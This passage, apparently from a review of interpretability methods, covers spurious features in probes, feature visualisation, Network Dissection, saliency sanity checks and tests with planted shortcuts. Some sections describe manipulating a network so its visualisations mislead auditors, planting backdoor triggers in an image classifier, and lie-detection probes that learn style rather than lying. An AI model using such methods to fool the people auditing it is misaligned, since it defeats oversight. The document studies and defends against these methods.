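The researchers tested the scores by leaving out one pair at a time and predicting its winner from the other pairs. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the whole model, and 96.5% with *probes*, which here are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, averaged over the passage.

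Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, and so on) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies may therefore learn style instead if its examples of lying share one. Making every sentence outrageously false did not necessarily help. One classifier, trained to separate false first-person passages from truthful third-person ones, still relied on grammatical person. It put a third-person passage in the third-person class by a wide margin, although every sentence was false.

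Counterexamples helped more. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature, the classifiers classified the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. They failed systematically when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, and most of these failures occurred when the weaker feature was safety-related, such as lying.

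When two features vary together, a single label doesn't show the classifier which one to learn. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy text from hedged, sad text learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad text from hedged, happy text learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

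People chose the experiments in this work, but AI systems ran most of them and also wrote and labelled most of the passages. The researchers' largest concern is that they only spot-checked the passages. They also did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%.

Next they named the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, this made fine-tuned models rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases. Probes barely changed, even though the model had processed the instruction before the passage.

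Simple geometry explains the result for probes. Let a be the change in the model's average activations when feature A switches value, and b the same for feature B. In training the two features always switch together, so the classes differ by a + b, and a probe learns roughly that direction. For a passage in which the features conflict, the score is proportional to

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

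The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. If feature A changes them by a vector a of length 3, and feature B by a vector b of length 2, the probe follows A. An instruction could change this only by changing a or b, and in the experiments it hardly altered how the model represents the passage.

Fine-tuning trains the model's answer, which depends on the instruction. Gradient starvation may even help here, because a model that can already apply the definition will label many training passages correctly from the start, which leaves little loss for the shortcut to reduce. This would also explain why naming a feature such as lying worked better in a model with 27 billion parameters, since a small model may be able to define lying but not recognise it in a passage.

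## Matching units inside the network to recognisable parts

A developer may want to know whether a classifier has learned parts of the object or has only found another shortcut. One way to check is to examine the network's *units*, the single neurons or channels that each compute one feature. (A channel applies the same pattern detector at every position, so its output is a map of where the pattern occurs.) Suppose a researcher thinks that one channel detects dogs' ears. This could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

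| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The unit looks like an ear detector | An image that strongly activates the unit, and in which people who don't know the expected answer recognise an ear |
| The unit responds to ears | High activations on ears in many real pictures, and low activations where there is no ear, including on the rest of the dog |
| The decision depends on the unit | A change in the network's answers when the researcher switches off the unit and leaves everything else alone |

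A unit can respond to ears even though the later layers don't use its output. It can also seem to detect ears in a synthetic image but respond mainly to something else in photographs.

### Synthesising an image for a unit

*Feature visualisation* starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. It uses the same kind of gradient as training, but the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. If a(x) is the unit's activation for picture x, the search looks for

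x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x), the *regulariser*, is a penalty on pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. To visualise a whole class, researchers usually maximise its score, not its probability, because the probability can also rise when the evidence for other classes falls.

Without a regulariser, the search usually produces meaningless, finely detailed noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to the method, relates this noise to adversarial examples. It attributes the noise partly to layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

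Suppose a noise pattern produces an activation of 50 in the unit and has a roughness of 400, while a drawing of an ear produces an activation of 20 and has a roughness of 50. Without a penalty, the search selects the noise. With a roughness penalty weighted by λ = 0.1, the noise scores 50 − 40 = 10 and the ear scores 20 − 5 = 15, so the search selects the ear. The final image therefore depends on the regulariser as well as the network.

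The guide describes three kinds of regulariser:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at every step. They also suppress real edges.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step remove patterns that work only at exact pixel positions.
- Learned priors restrict the search to pictures that a generative model considers realistic. The results look best, but it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what from the generative model.

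A single optimised image can also give the wrong idea of what a unit detects. An image optimised to activate one unit in GoogLeNet showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs supported this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so it does not correspond to any single part.

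Even good-looking visualisations may not help people much. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two large experiments in which feature visualisations were no more informative to people than simple baselines. The institute's researchers also found that single units don't become easier to interpret as vision models get larger, and may become harder.

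### Comparing a unit with labelled parts

Whether a unit responds to ears is a question about real pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, answer it with a collection of pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. The collection also has labels for scenes, textures and colours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
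2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold. Call this area M.
4. Compare M with the area L that people labelled with a concept, such as "ear".

The score is the *intersection over union*, summed over the pictures:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Suppose ears cover 10,000 pixels in the collection, the unit's marked area covers 15,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 15,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, and the score is 3,000/22,000, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and label it with the concept that scores highest.

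This threshold is so low that an overlap of only 1,000 pixels would be enough. The score would be 1,000/24,000, or 0.042, and the unit would count as an ear detector even though 93% of its marked area lay outside ears. Changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for describing a particular unit.

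Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw the regions that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The list of concepts lacks good words for many simple patterns, and a unit that detects something missing from the list will get a low score or a misleading label.

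They also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They used a random rotation to replace the 256 units of one layer with mixtures of those units, and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation. The network gave exactly the same answers as before, but its units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts.

Random mixtures of units are not as readable as the units themselves, so readable units are not just a by-product of a good classifier. The test also shows that a network can use ears without having a single unit that detects ears, because the information may be spread over many units, so a low score is weak evidence that a classifier ignores a part.

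### Training without backgrounds

If a classifier has learned the object instead of its surroundings, its visualisations might show the object more clearly. Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues tested this idea in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (2023), using PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes and an outline of every object. They trained four ResNet-18 networks that differed only in the backgrounds of their training pictures, and tested them all on ordinary photographs. They then visualised the class outputs with a simple penalty on large pixel values.

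| Training pictures | Validation accuracy | What the visualisations showed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.8% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black background | 83.6% | Ears and eyes for "cat", an orange pot and green leaves for "potted plant" |
| Noise background | 79.0% | Sharper edges for "cat" but no recognisable cat, and only noise for "TV monitor" |
| Half black background, half unmodified | 88.8% | Similar object features, plus surroundings such as the table under a plant |

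The researchers judged by eye how recognisable the images were, without independent raters or a score. This is a weakness because a person who expects a cat can easily find ears in an ambiguous pattern, and they call for quantitative tests to confirm their conclusions. The researchers' conclusion that the altered backgrounds improved accuracy is true only of the training pictures, where all four networks scored above 99%. Validation accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points.

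The noise-background result also makes the explanation doubtful. Neither the black nor the noise backgrounds contained scenery, so both networks had to learn from the object and its outline. If clear visualisations came from relying on the object, the two networks should have produced similar ones. The noise may have made the object's edges harder to find, as Nielsen and colleagues suggest, or it may have changed how the network responds to the noise that a visualisation starts from.

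A recognisable cat also doesn't mean that the classifier can handle new backgrounds. For example, the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on images with black backgrounds did poorly on objects in front of random scenes. A network may also learn features of a background that is uninformative. *Feature contamination* (2024) added background pixels unrelated to the label to CIFAR-10 pictures, and visualisations suggested that a ResNet-32 had still learned features of the background.

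### Visualisations after adversarial training

Adversarial training, which makes a network withstand small worst-case changes to its input, has a more striking effect on visualisations. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) compared the *representation* R(x), the list of activations just before the classification layer, in standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

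In one experiment they tried to reconstruct a picture from its representation. They started from an unrelated picture x₁ and searched for the change δ that brought its representation closest to that of a target picture x₂:

min over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

With the standard network, the search often ended with a picture that still looked like x₁ but had nearly the same representation as x₂. With the adversarially trained network, the result resembled x₂, even for pictures from classes that were not in the training data.

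They then limited how far the search could move from x₁. In the standard network, small changes were enough to match the target closely. In the adversarially trained network, the search had to move much further than the distance used in training.

This probably explains why feature visualisation also improved. In a standard network, changes too small to notice can activate a unit strongly, so the search can succeed without producing anything visible. Adversarial training prevents this. Engstrom and colleagues maximised single entries of the representation without any regulariser and got recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. The same entry gave the same pattern from different starting pictures. The test photographs that activated it most also contained that pattern, which shows that the units respond to these patterns in real pictures too.

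*Feature Purification* (2020) proposes a related theory that standard training leaves dense mixtures of many patterns in the weights, which look meaningless when visualised, and that adversarial training removes them. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and 150 ImageNet classes and also found that adversarially trained networks had features closer to those of real pictures. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 85%.

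### Simple units in a network that prefers shape

A unit can match a recognisable pattern that is not part of an object, such as a striped texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) applied Network Dissection to standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarially trained networks had fewer units for objects and parts than the standard ones, even though their average shape bias on cue-conflict images was 67%, compared with 25% for the standard networks.

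In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while part detectors fell by 26% and object detectors by 20%. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors and gained 40 sky detectors. Training a ResNet-50 on stylised images had a similar effect, giving it more texture units and fewer object units than a standard ResNet-50. Fine-tuning it on ordinary photographs reversed both changes.

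A classifier can recognise shape by combining units that each detect something simple. Suppose one channel detects horizontal lines and another detects vertical lines. Later layers could then detect a square by adding 1 for a horizontal line at the top or bottom and for a vertical line at the left or right, and subtracting 1 for a vertical line at the top or bottom and for a horizontal line at the left or right. The outline of a square scores 4. Woven cloth, which has both kinds of line everywhere, scores 4 − 4 = 0.

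The classifier responds to the arrangement of the lines, yet Network Dissection would probably label both channels as texture detectors. If a researcher switched off the horizontal channel, the square's score would fall from 4 to 2, so this "texture" unit matters for recognising shape.

Chen and colleagues found such units by switching off one channel at a time. A channel's *shape score* is the number of conflict images that the network classified by shape with the channel on and classified differently with it off. Its *texture score* is the same count for images first classified by texture. One AlexNet channel labelled "spiralled" responded to round patterns such as wheels and clocks. Its shape score was 18 and its texture score was 22, so the label described only part of what it did. In the standard AlexNet, texture-labelled units mattered almost twice as much for texture decisions as for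 shape decisions. In the adversarially trained version, they mattered about equally for both.

The concept list may exaggerate the contrast between the units and the network's behaviour. It has no entries for single lines or silhouettes, so a unit that detected part of an outline might be labelled as texture. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such concepts. A high shape bias alone doesn't prove that a network recognises shape well, but the adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy than the standard ones when the researchers shuffled pieces of photographs. On pictures that both ResNet-50s had classified correctly, shuffling reduced accuracy to 34% for the adversarially trained network and 58% for the standard one, which suggests that the adversarially trained network depended more on how the pieces were arranged.

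### Visualisations unrelated to normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Their method works because a synthetic image is easy to tell from a photograph at every stage of the search, from the initial noise to the final result.

Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and built a new unit

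A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

where k is a very large number. Let F = 5, D = 2 and k = 1,000. For a photograph, the second term is zero and A = 5, the same as the feather unit. For a synthetic image, the first term is zero and A = 2, the same as the doughnut unit. A visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although in photographs A responds only to feathers.

They did this for every unit in the last layer of an ImageNet network, which let them swap the visualisations between classes or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally made a mistake. A second method needs no such classifier. Visualisations activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added computations that start only when activation exceeds the level photographs reach. All 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer then produced nearly the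 same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

These manipulations matter most to an outside auditor who doesn't trust the developer. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues propose another check. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the activations from visualisations and photographs in every layer of an unmodified network, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The test covered one visualisation method, though a widely used one, and the class outputs of one network.

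Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no visualisation based only on a unit's highest and lowest points can guarantee good predictions of its response to other pictures, because two units can have the same maximum and minimum and behave quite differently in between. This holds even if the unit is assumed to belong to a trained neural network. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so visualisations may still be informative about many real units. They recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and advise combining visualisations with real pictures, although these can also mislead.

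One possible answer is to stop maximising the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real reference pictures, either from the class or from the crops that activate a unit most. It adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the reference pictures. This prevents the abnormally high activations that Geirhos and colleagues exploited. For inner units, the method also weights each activation by its estimated influence on the unit, to keep grass, for example, out of the visualisation of a beak detector.

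The images are much easier to recognise than those from the earlier method MACO. For a ResNet-50, CLIP named the right class for 66.6% of them, 12.9% of MACO's images and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants who described an image without knowing its class also came closer to the right answer.

This is good evidence that the images are readable, but weaker evidence that they describe the network faithfully, because some of the realism comes from the reference pictures. The method compares sorted activations, so it controls how strongly each pattern occurs but not where. For example, it treats activations of 0, 3 and 1 at three positions as a perfect match for 3, 1 and 0. The method therefore reveals little about whether the network needs the parts to be in the right arrangement, and Görgün and colleagues report that it has difficulty with complex arrangements.

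### Features from sparse autoencoders and automatic scores

Many units mix several concepts, so researchers now often study the entries of a sparse autoencoder instead. They can also use the autoencoder to suppress a shortcut. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that researchers have recovered entries for object parts, textures and other concepts from vision models. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of entries, too many for people to inspect, so researchers need to score them automatically.

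*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced one called the MonoSemanticity score. It measures whether the pictures that activate a unit resemble one another. If aₙ is the unit's activation for picture n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of pictures n and m according to a separate image encoder, the score is

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

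summed over all pairs of different pictures. Suppose two dog pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to a picture of a car. If the activations are 1 for each dog and 0.1 for the car, the score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.2 = 0.78. If the car also activates the unit at 1, the score falls to 1.3/3 = 0.43.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses this score as its main measure of interpretability. But a high score doesn't show that a unit detects part of an object, because the score measures consistency using the separate encoder, and a shortcut can be perfectly consistent. For example, photographs of cows on grass resemble one another whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass. Conversely, a unit that responds precisely to a watermark could get a low score if the watermark appears on many different kinds of picture.

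Other scores avoid some of these assumptions, but even a perfectly accurate one would not show whether the classifier uses a unit. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate encoder. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems have developed an estimator that predicts how well people will understand a unit from the pictures that activate it most and least.

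Looking only at pictures of the expected concept can also mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found an entry for DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that even the pictures that activate a feature most may fail to explain it if the feature isn't tied to one place in the picture.

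### Switching a feature off

Stevens and colleagues go further and test whether the decision depends on a feature. For each small patch of a picture, they take the network's activations x and the autoencoder's list of entries f. They change one entry, which gives a new list f′, and replace x with

x′ = x + W(f′ − f)

where W is the matrix that turns entries back into activations. Only the difference between the lists enters the formula, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't affect the result.

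In one example, CLIP classified a bird as a blue jay, and an entry that seemed to stand for blue feathers was active on its wing. When the researchers reduced this entry, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another example, suppressing a "sand" entry in DINOv2 changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth" and "water" and left other areas mostly unchanged.

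These examples are persuasive because random damage to the network would be unlikely to remove just the blue from the bird. But the researchers found the features by manually exploring pictures, and they present examples instead of success rates. A stronger test would use many pictures and compare each change with equally large changes to unrelated features.

If switching off a unit that detects ears has no effect, the network may still rely on ears, because a second unit may also detect them. The researcher would have to switch off both units together to see the dependence.

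A network can depend on a real part without using it sensibly. The patch with a junco's eye and beak worked even in the corner of hummingbird photographs. To detect this failure, a researcher has to switch the unit off and also move the part away from the object.

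## Testing interpretability tools on shortcuts that are known to be there

Interpretability tools are hard to check because people use them when they don't know which cues a classifier relies on. If a tool highlights the corner of a chest X-ray, either the network uses the corner or the tool is wrong. If it highlights the lungs, the result may match what the user expected without showing what the network uses.

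Researchers can test an interpretability tool against a known answer by planting a shortcut. They add a mark to the training pictures of one class, train a network, and then add the mark to pictures of other classes. If the network now assigns most of these pictures to the marked class, it uses the mark. A fair test also needs a control network that doesn't use the mark, because a tool that highlights the mark in both networks shows only that the mark is in the picture.

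### Attribution maps and sanity checks

Attribution maps score the parts of a picture by their influence on the decision, and the simplest uses the input gradient, ∂S/∂x, of the class score S at each pixel x. Other methods build on it or replace it:

- *Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a baseline picture, often plain black, to the real one, and multiplies by the difference between the two.
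- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture.
- *Guided backpropagation* discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit on the way back to the pixels.
- *Grad-CAM* uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of regions.
- *Occlusion* covers one region at a time and records how far the score falls.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't need a planted shortcut. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

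Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken this map for a good explanation, even though the network could no longer recognize a bird.

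The result depends partly on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these too. When a picture contains a single object, the object's edges may dominate the map whatever the network has learned.

Passing that test shows only that the map depends on the network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can distinguish a mark that the network uses from one that is merely visible. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no picture did. The watermark helps predict the class only in the first version, and networks trained on that version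 did much worse once the watermark no longer correlated with the class.

All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%.

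Some of the importance that the maps assign to the watermark may be real even in the control networks. A watermark can disrupt a network trained without them, and such networks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures. But a developer looking for a learned shortcut would have seen much the same map in every case.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures stayed the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. This can happen with gradient times input. If a watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 and the gradient is 0.5, the pixel's score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the reversed code, the pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.2 and the gradient is −0.5, so the size of the score falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

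### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

A user who doesn't know about a shortcut may never look at the pictures that would reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to pictures in one class. They counted a network as using the shortcut if adding it to pictures from the other classes switched more than 85% of the network's predictions to that class, and as normal if none of the three shortcuts switched more than 10%.

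They compared maps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a marked picture and the true location of the shortcut (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Maps of an unmarked picture from the shortcut and normal networks (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
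| Maps of a marked picture from the shortcut and normal networks (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Guided backpropagation located the tag best, but it gave similar maps for the network that ignored the tag. None of the methods located the blur well.

The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but the scores for other concepts did not reveal either. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced a decision. For a tagged picture, the list contained mostly tagged pictures, but the user had to start from a tagged picture and notice that the listed pictures also had the tag.

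They then asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers. About half had trained a model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
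|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not heard about shortcuts rated the shortcut classifier 3 when they saw an explanation and 4 when they saw only predictions. Explanations made them slightly more cautious, but training-point ranking lowered the rating of the normal classifier just as much. Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV gave a rating below the midpoint.

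*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. The gradient maps in the 2022 study also differed between the two networks on unmarked pictures. But a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with, and may not recognise a warning in its explanations.

A simple case in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is more encouraging. A network had learned that a small white square in the top left corner meant "automobile". Even on pictures without the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell in that corner 92% of the time, and the peak of the gradient map 56%. This makes sense because the network needs the pixels in that corner to detect that the square is missing. Clark and colleagues saw no such effect with their watermark, which also had a fixed position,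 but they didn't test Grad-CAM.

### Can people identify a planted trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, scored tools by whether they helped people identify triggers. They planted 12 in an ImageNet classifier:

- Four were patches, such as a smiley face that turned any picture into "bullfrog". They worked 92% to 98% of the time.
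- Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the look of jellybeans, which turned a piggy bank into "ruler". They worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- Four were ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork, which signalled "cicada". They worked 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the patches. Most were hardly better than an edge detector at locating the patches, and only occlusion was consistently better.

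They then tested nine tools that synthesise or assemble inputs without any picture of the trigger. Such a tool starts from the suspicious class and searches for a patch p that solves

max over p of E[ log P(target class | x with p pasted in) ]

where E is the average over ordinary pictures x. The gradient shows how to change the patch, so the search can reach patterns that no available picture contains. An attribution map can only score what is already in a picture. If no test picture has a smiley face, no map of the test set can highlight one.

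For each tool, 100 people saw its images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. The table averages the results over the four triggers of each kind and omits four of the tools.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a trigger scanner | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
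| Feature visualisation of the class output (smooth-image version) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patch drawn by an adjusted image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| SNAFUE, which searches real image patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With the best single tool, people chose correctly 47% of the time, and no tool worked reliably for styles. The task was also easier than real debugging because the tools were given the target class, the participants had a list of options, and planted triggers tend to be unusually strong. But SNAFUE also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, pasting a cat into a picture of a photocopier could change an ordinary network's answer to "printer".

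A 2024 competition used the same benchmark. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report a new record but conclude that it is still hard to help people diagnose triggers reliably. The third-placed method, *TextCAVs* (2024), tests a network for concepts described in words. It also helped identify all four of the competition's secret triggers.

### Sufficient input subsets

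Another way to examine a decision is to ask how little of the picture the network needs. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set S of pixels for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the network's confidence in class c, x_S is the picture with everything outside S masked, and τ is a threshold such as 99%. The search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least, and so finds a small set that is still enough.

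Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied this to CIFAR-10. They kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest, about 51 of 1,024, and masked the rest. Four people shown such pictures named the object 19.2% of the time. The networks did far better:

| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained and tested on selected 5% | Retrained and tested on random 5% |
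|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on full pictures. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a network treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. They also found it in an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, a network needed on average 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay near the border. For a pizza, they lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

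The retraining results suggest that the selected pixels carry information that generalises to new pictures. Another possible explanation is that the pixels' positions reveal the class, even if their colours do not, because the first network's prediction determines which pixels remain. The researchers selected pixels for the predicted class to avoid leaking the true label, but the prediction is right more than 90% of the time.

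The result also doesn't show that the network relied on those pixels to classify the full picture. Suppose a bird's head, its wings and the sky each add 5 points to the score, and 4 points are enough for high confidence. The search might mask the head and wings and return only the sky. The sky is sufficient, but the network used all three to classify the full picture, and masking the sky alone would not change its answer.

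The search algorithm can also affect which sufficient set of pixels is selected. With ResNet-20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties, and a faster version of the search selected different pixels. The sets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of pictures reduced to the 5% of pixels selected using that network, but another ResNet-18 classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Some sets may therefore depend on quirks in how one network responds to heavily masked pictures, which are unlike its training data.

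### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests often vary how strongly the network relies on the planted shortcut. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) made ten training sets, adding a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. As more training pictures contained the lens, the share of variation it explained at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

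They also tested the network that had never seen the lens, using pictures in which the lens was correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. A linear probe, which tests whether the lens can be predicted from a layer, gave it up to 12%. If the lens usually appears with melanoma, any layer that encodes melanoma helps to predict the lens. ICON still needs a list of concepts, but it reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained, which can be a sign that the list is missing a shortcut.

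Other methods fail this kind of test. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measured whether the importance a method gives to real concepts falls as a network comes to prefer a planted shortcut. For one version of PCBM, a method that approximates a classifier with weighted concepts, importance moved in the wrong direction on face photographs. Its correlation was −0.84, while a good method's would be strongly positive.

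*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports clearer success in detecting shortcuts in classifiers that combine images and text. Its method measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a decision and compares the result with a reference population. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms on shortcut-free inputs.

Rare shortcuts are easy to miss when a person looks at one saliency map at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides pictures into labelled segments and tabulates the average attribution of each. This revealed shortcuts in only a small fraction of the pictures, including some that barely affected accuracy.

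Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find readable features and to suppress shortcuts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested them on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

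A tool may also pass a planted test and still be of little practical use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports on two networks trained on X-rays from one American hospital and tested on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test for both networks. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and whether this separated correct findings from false alarms.

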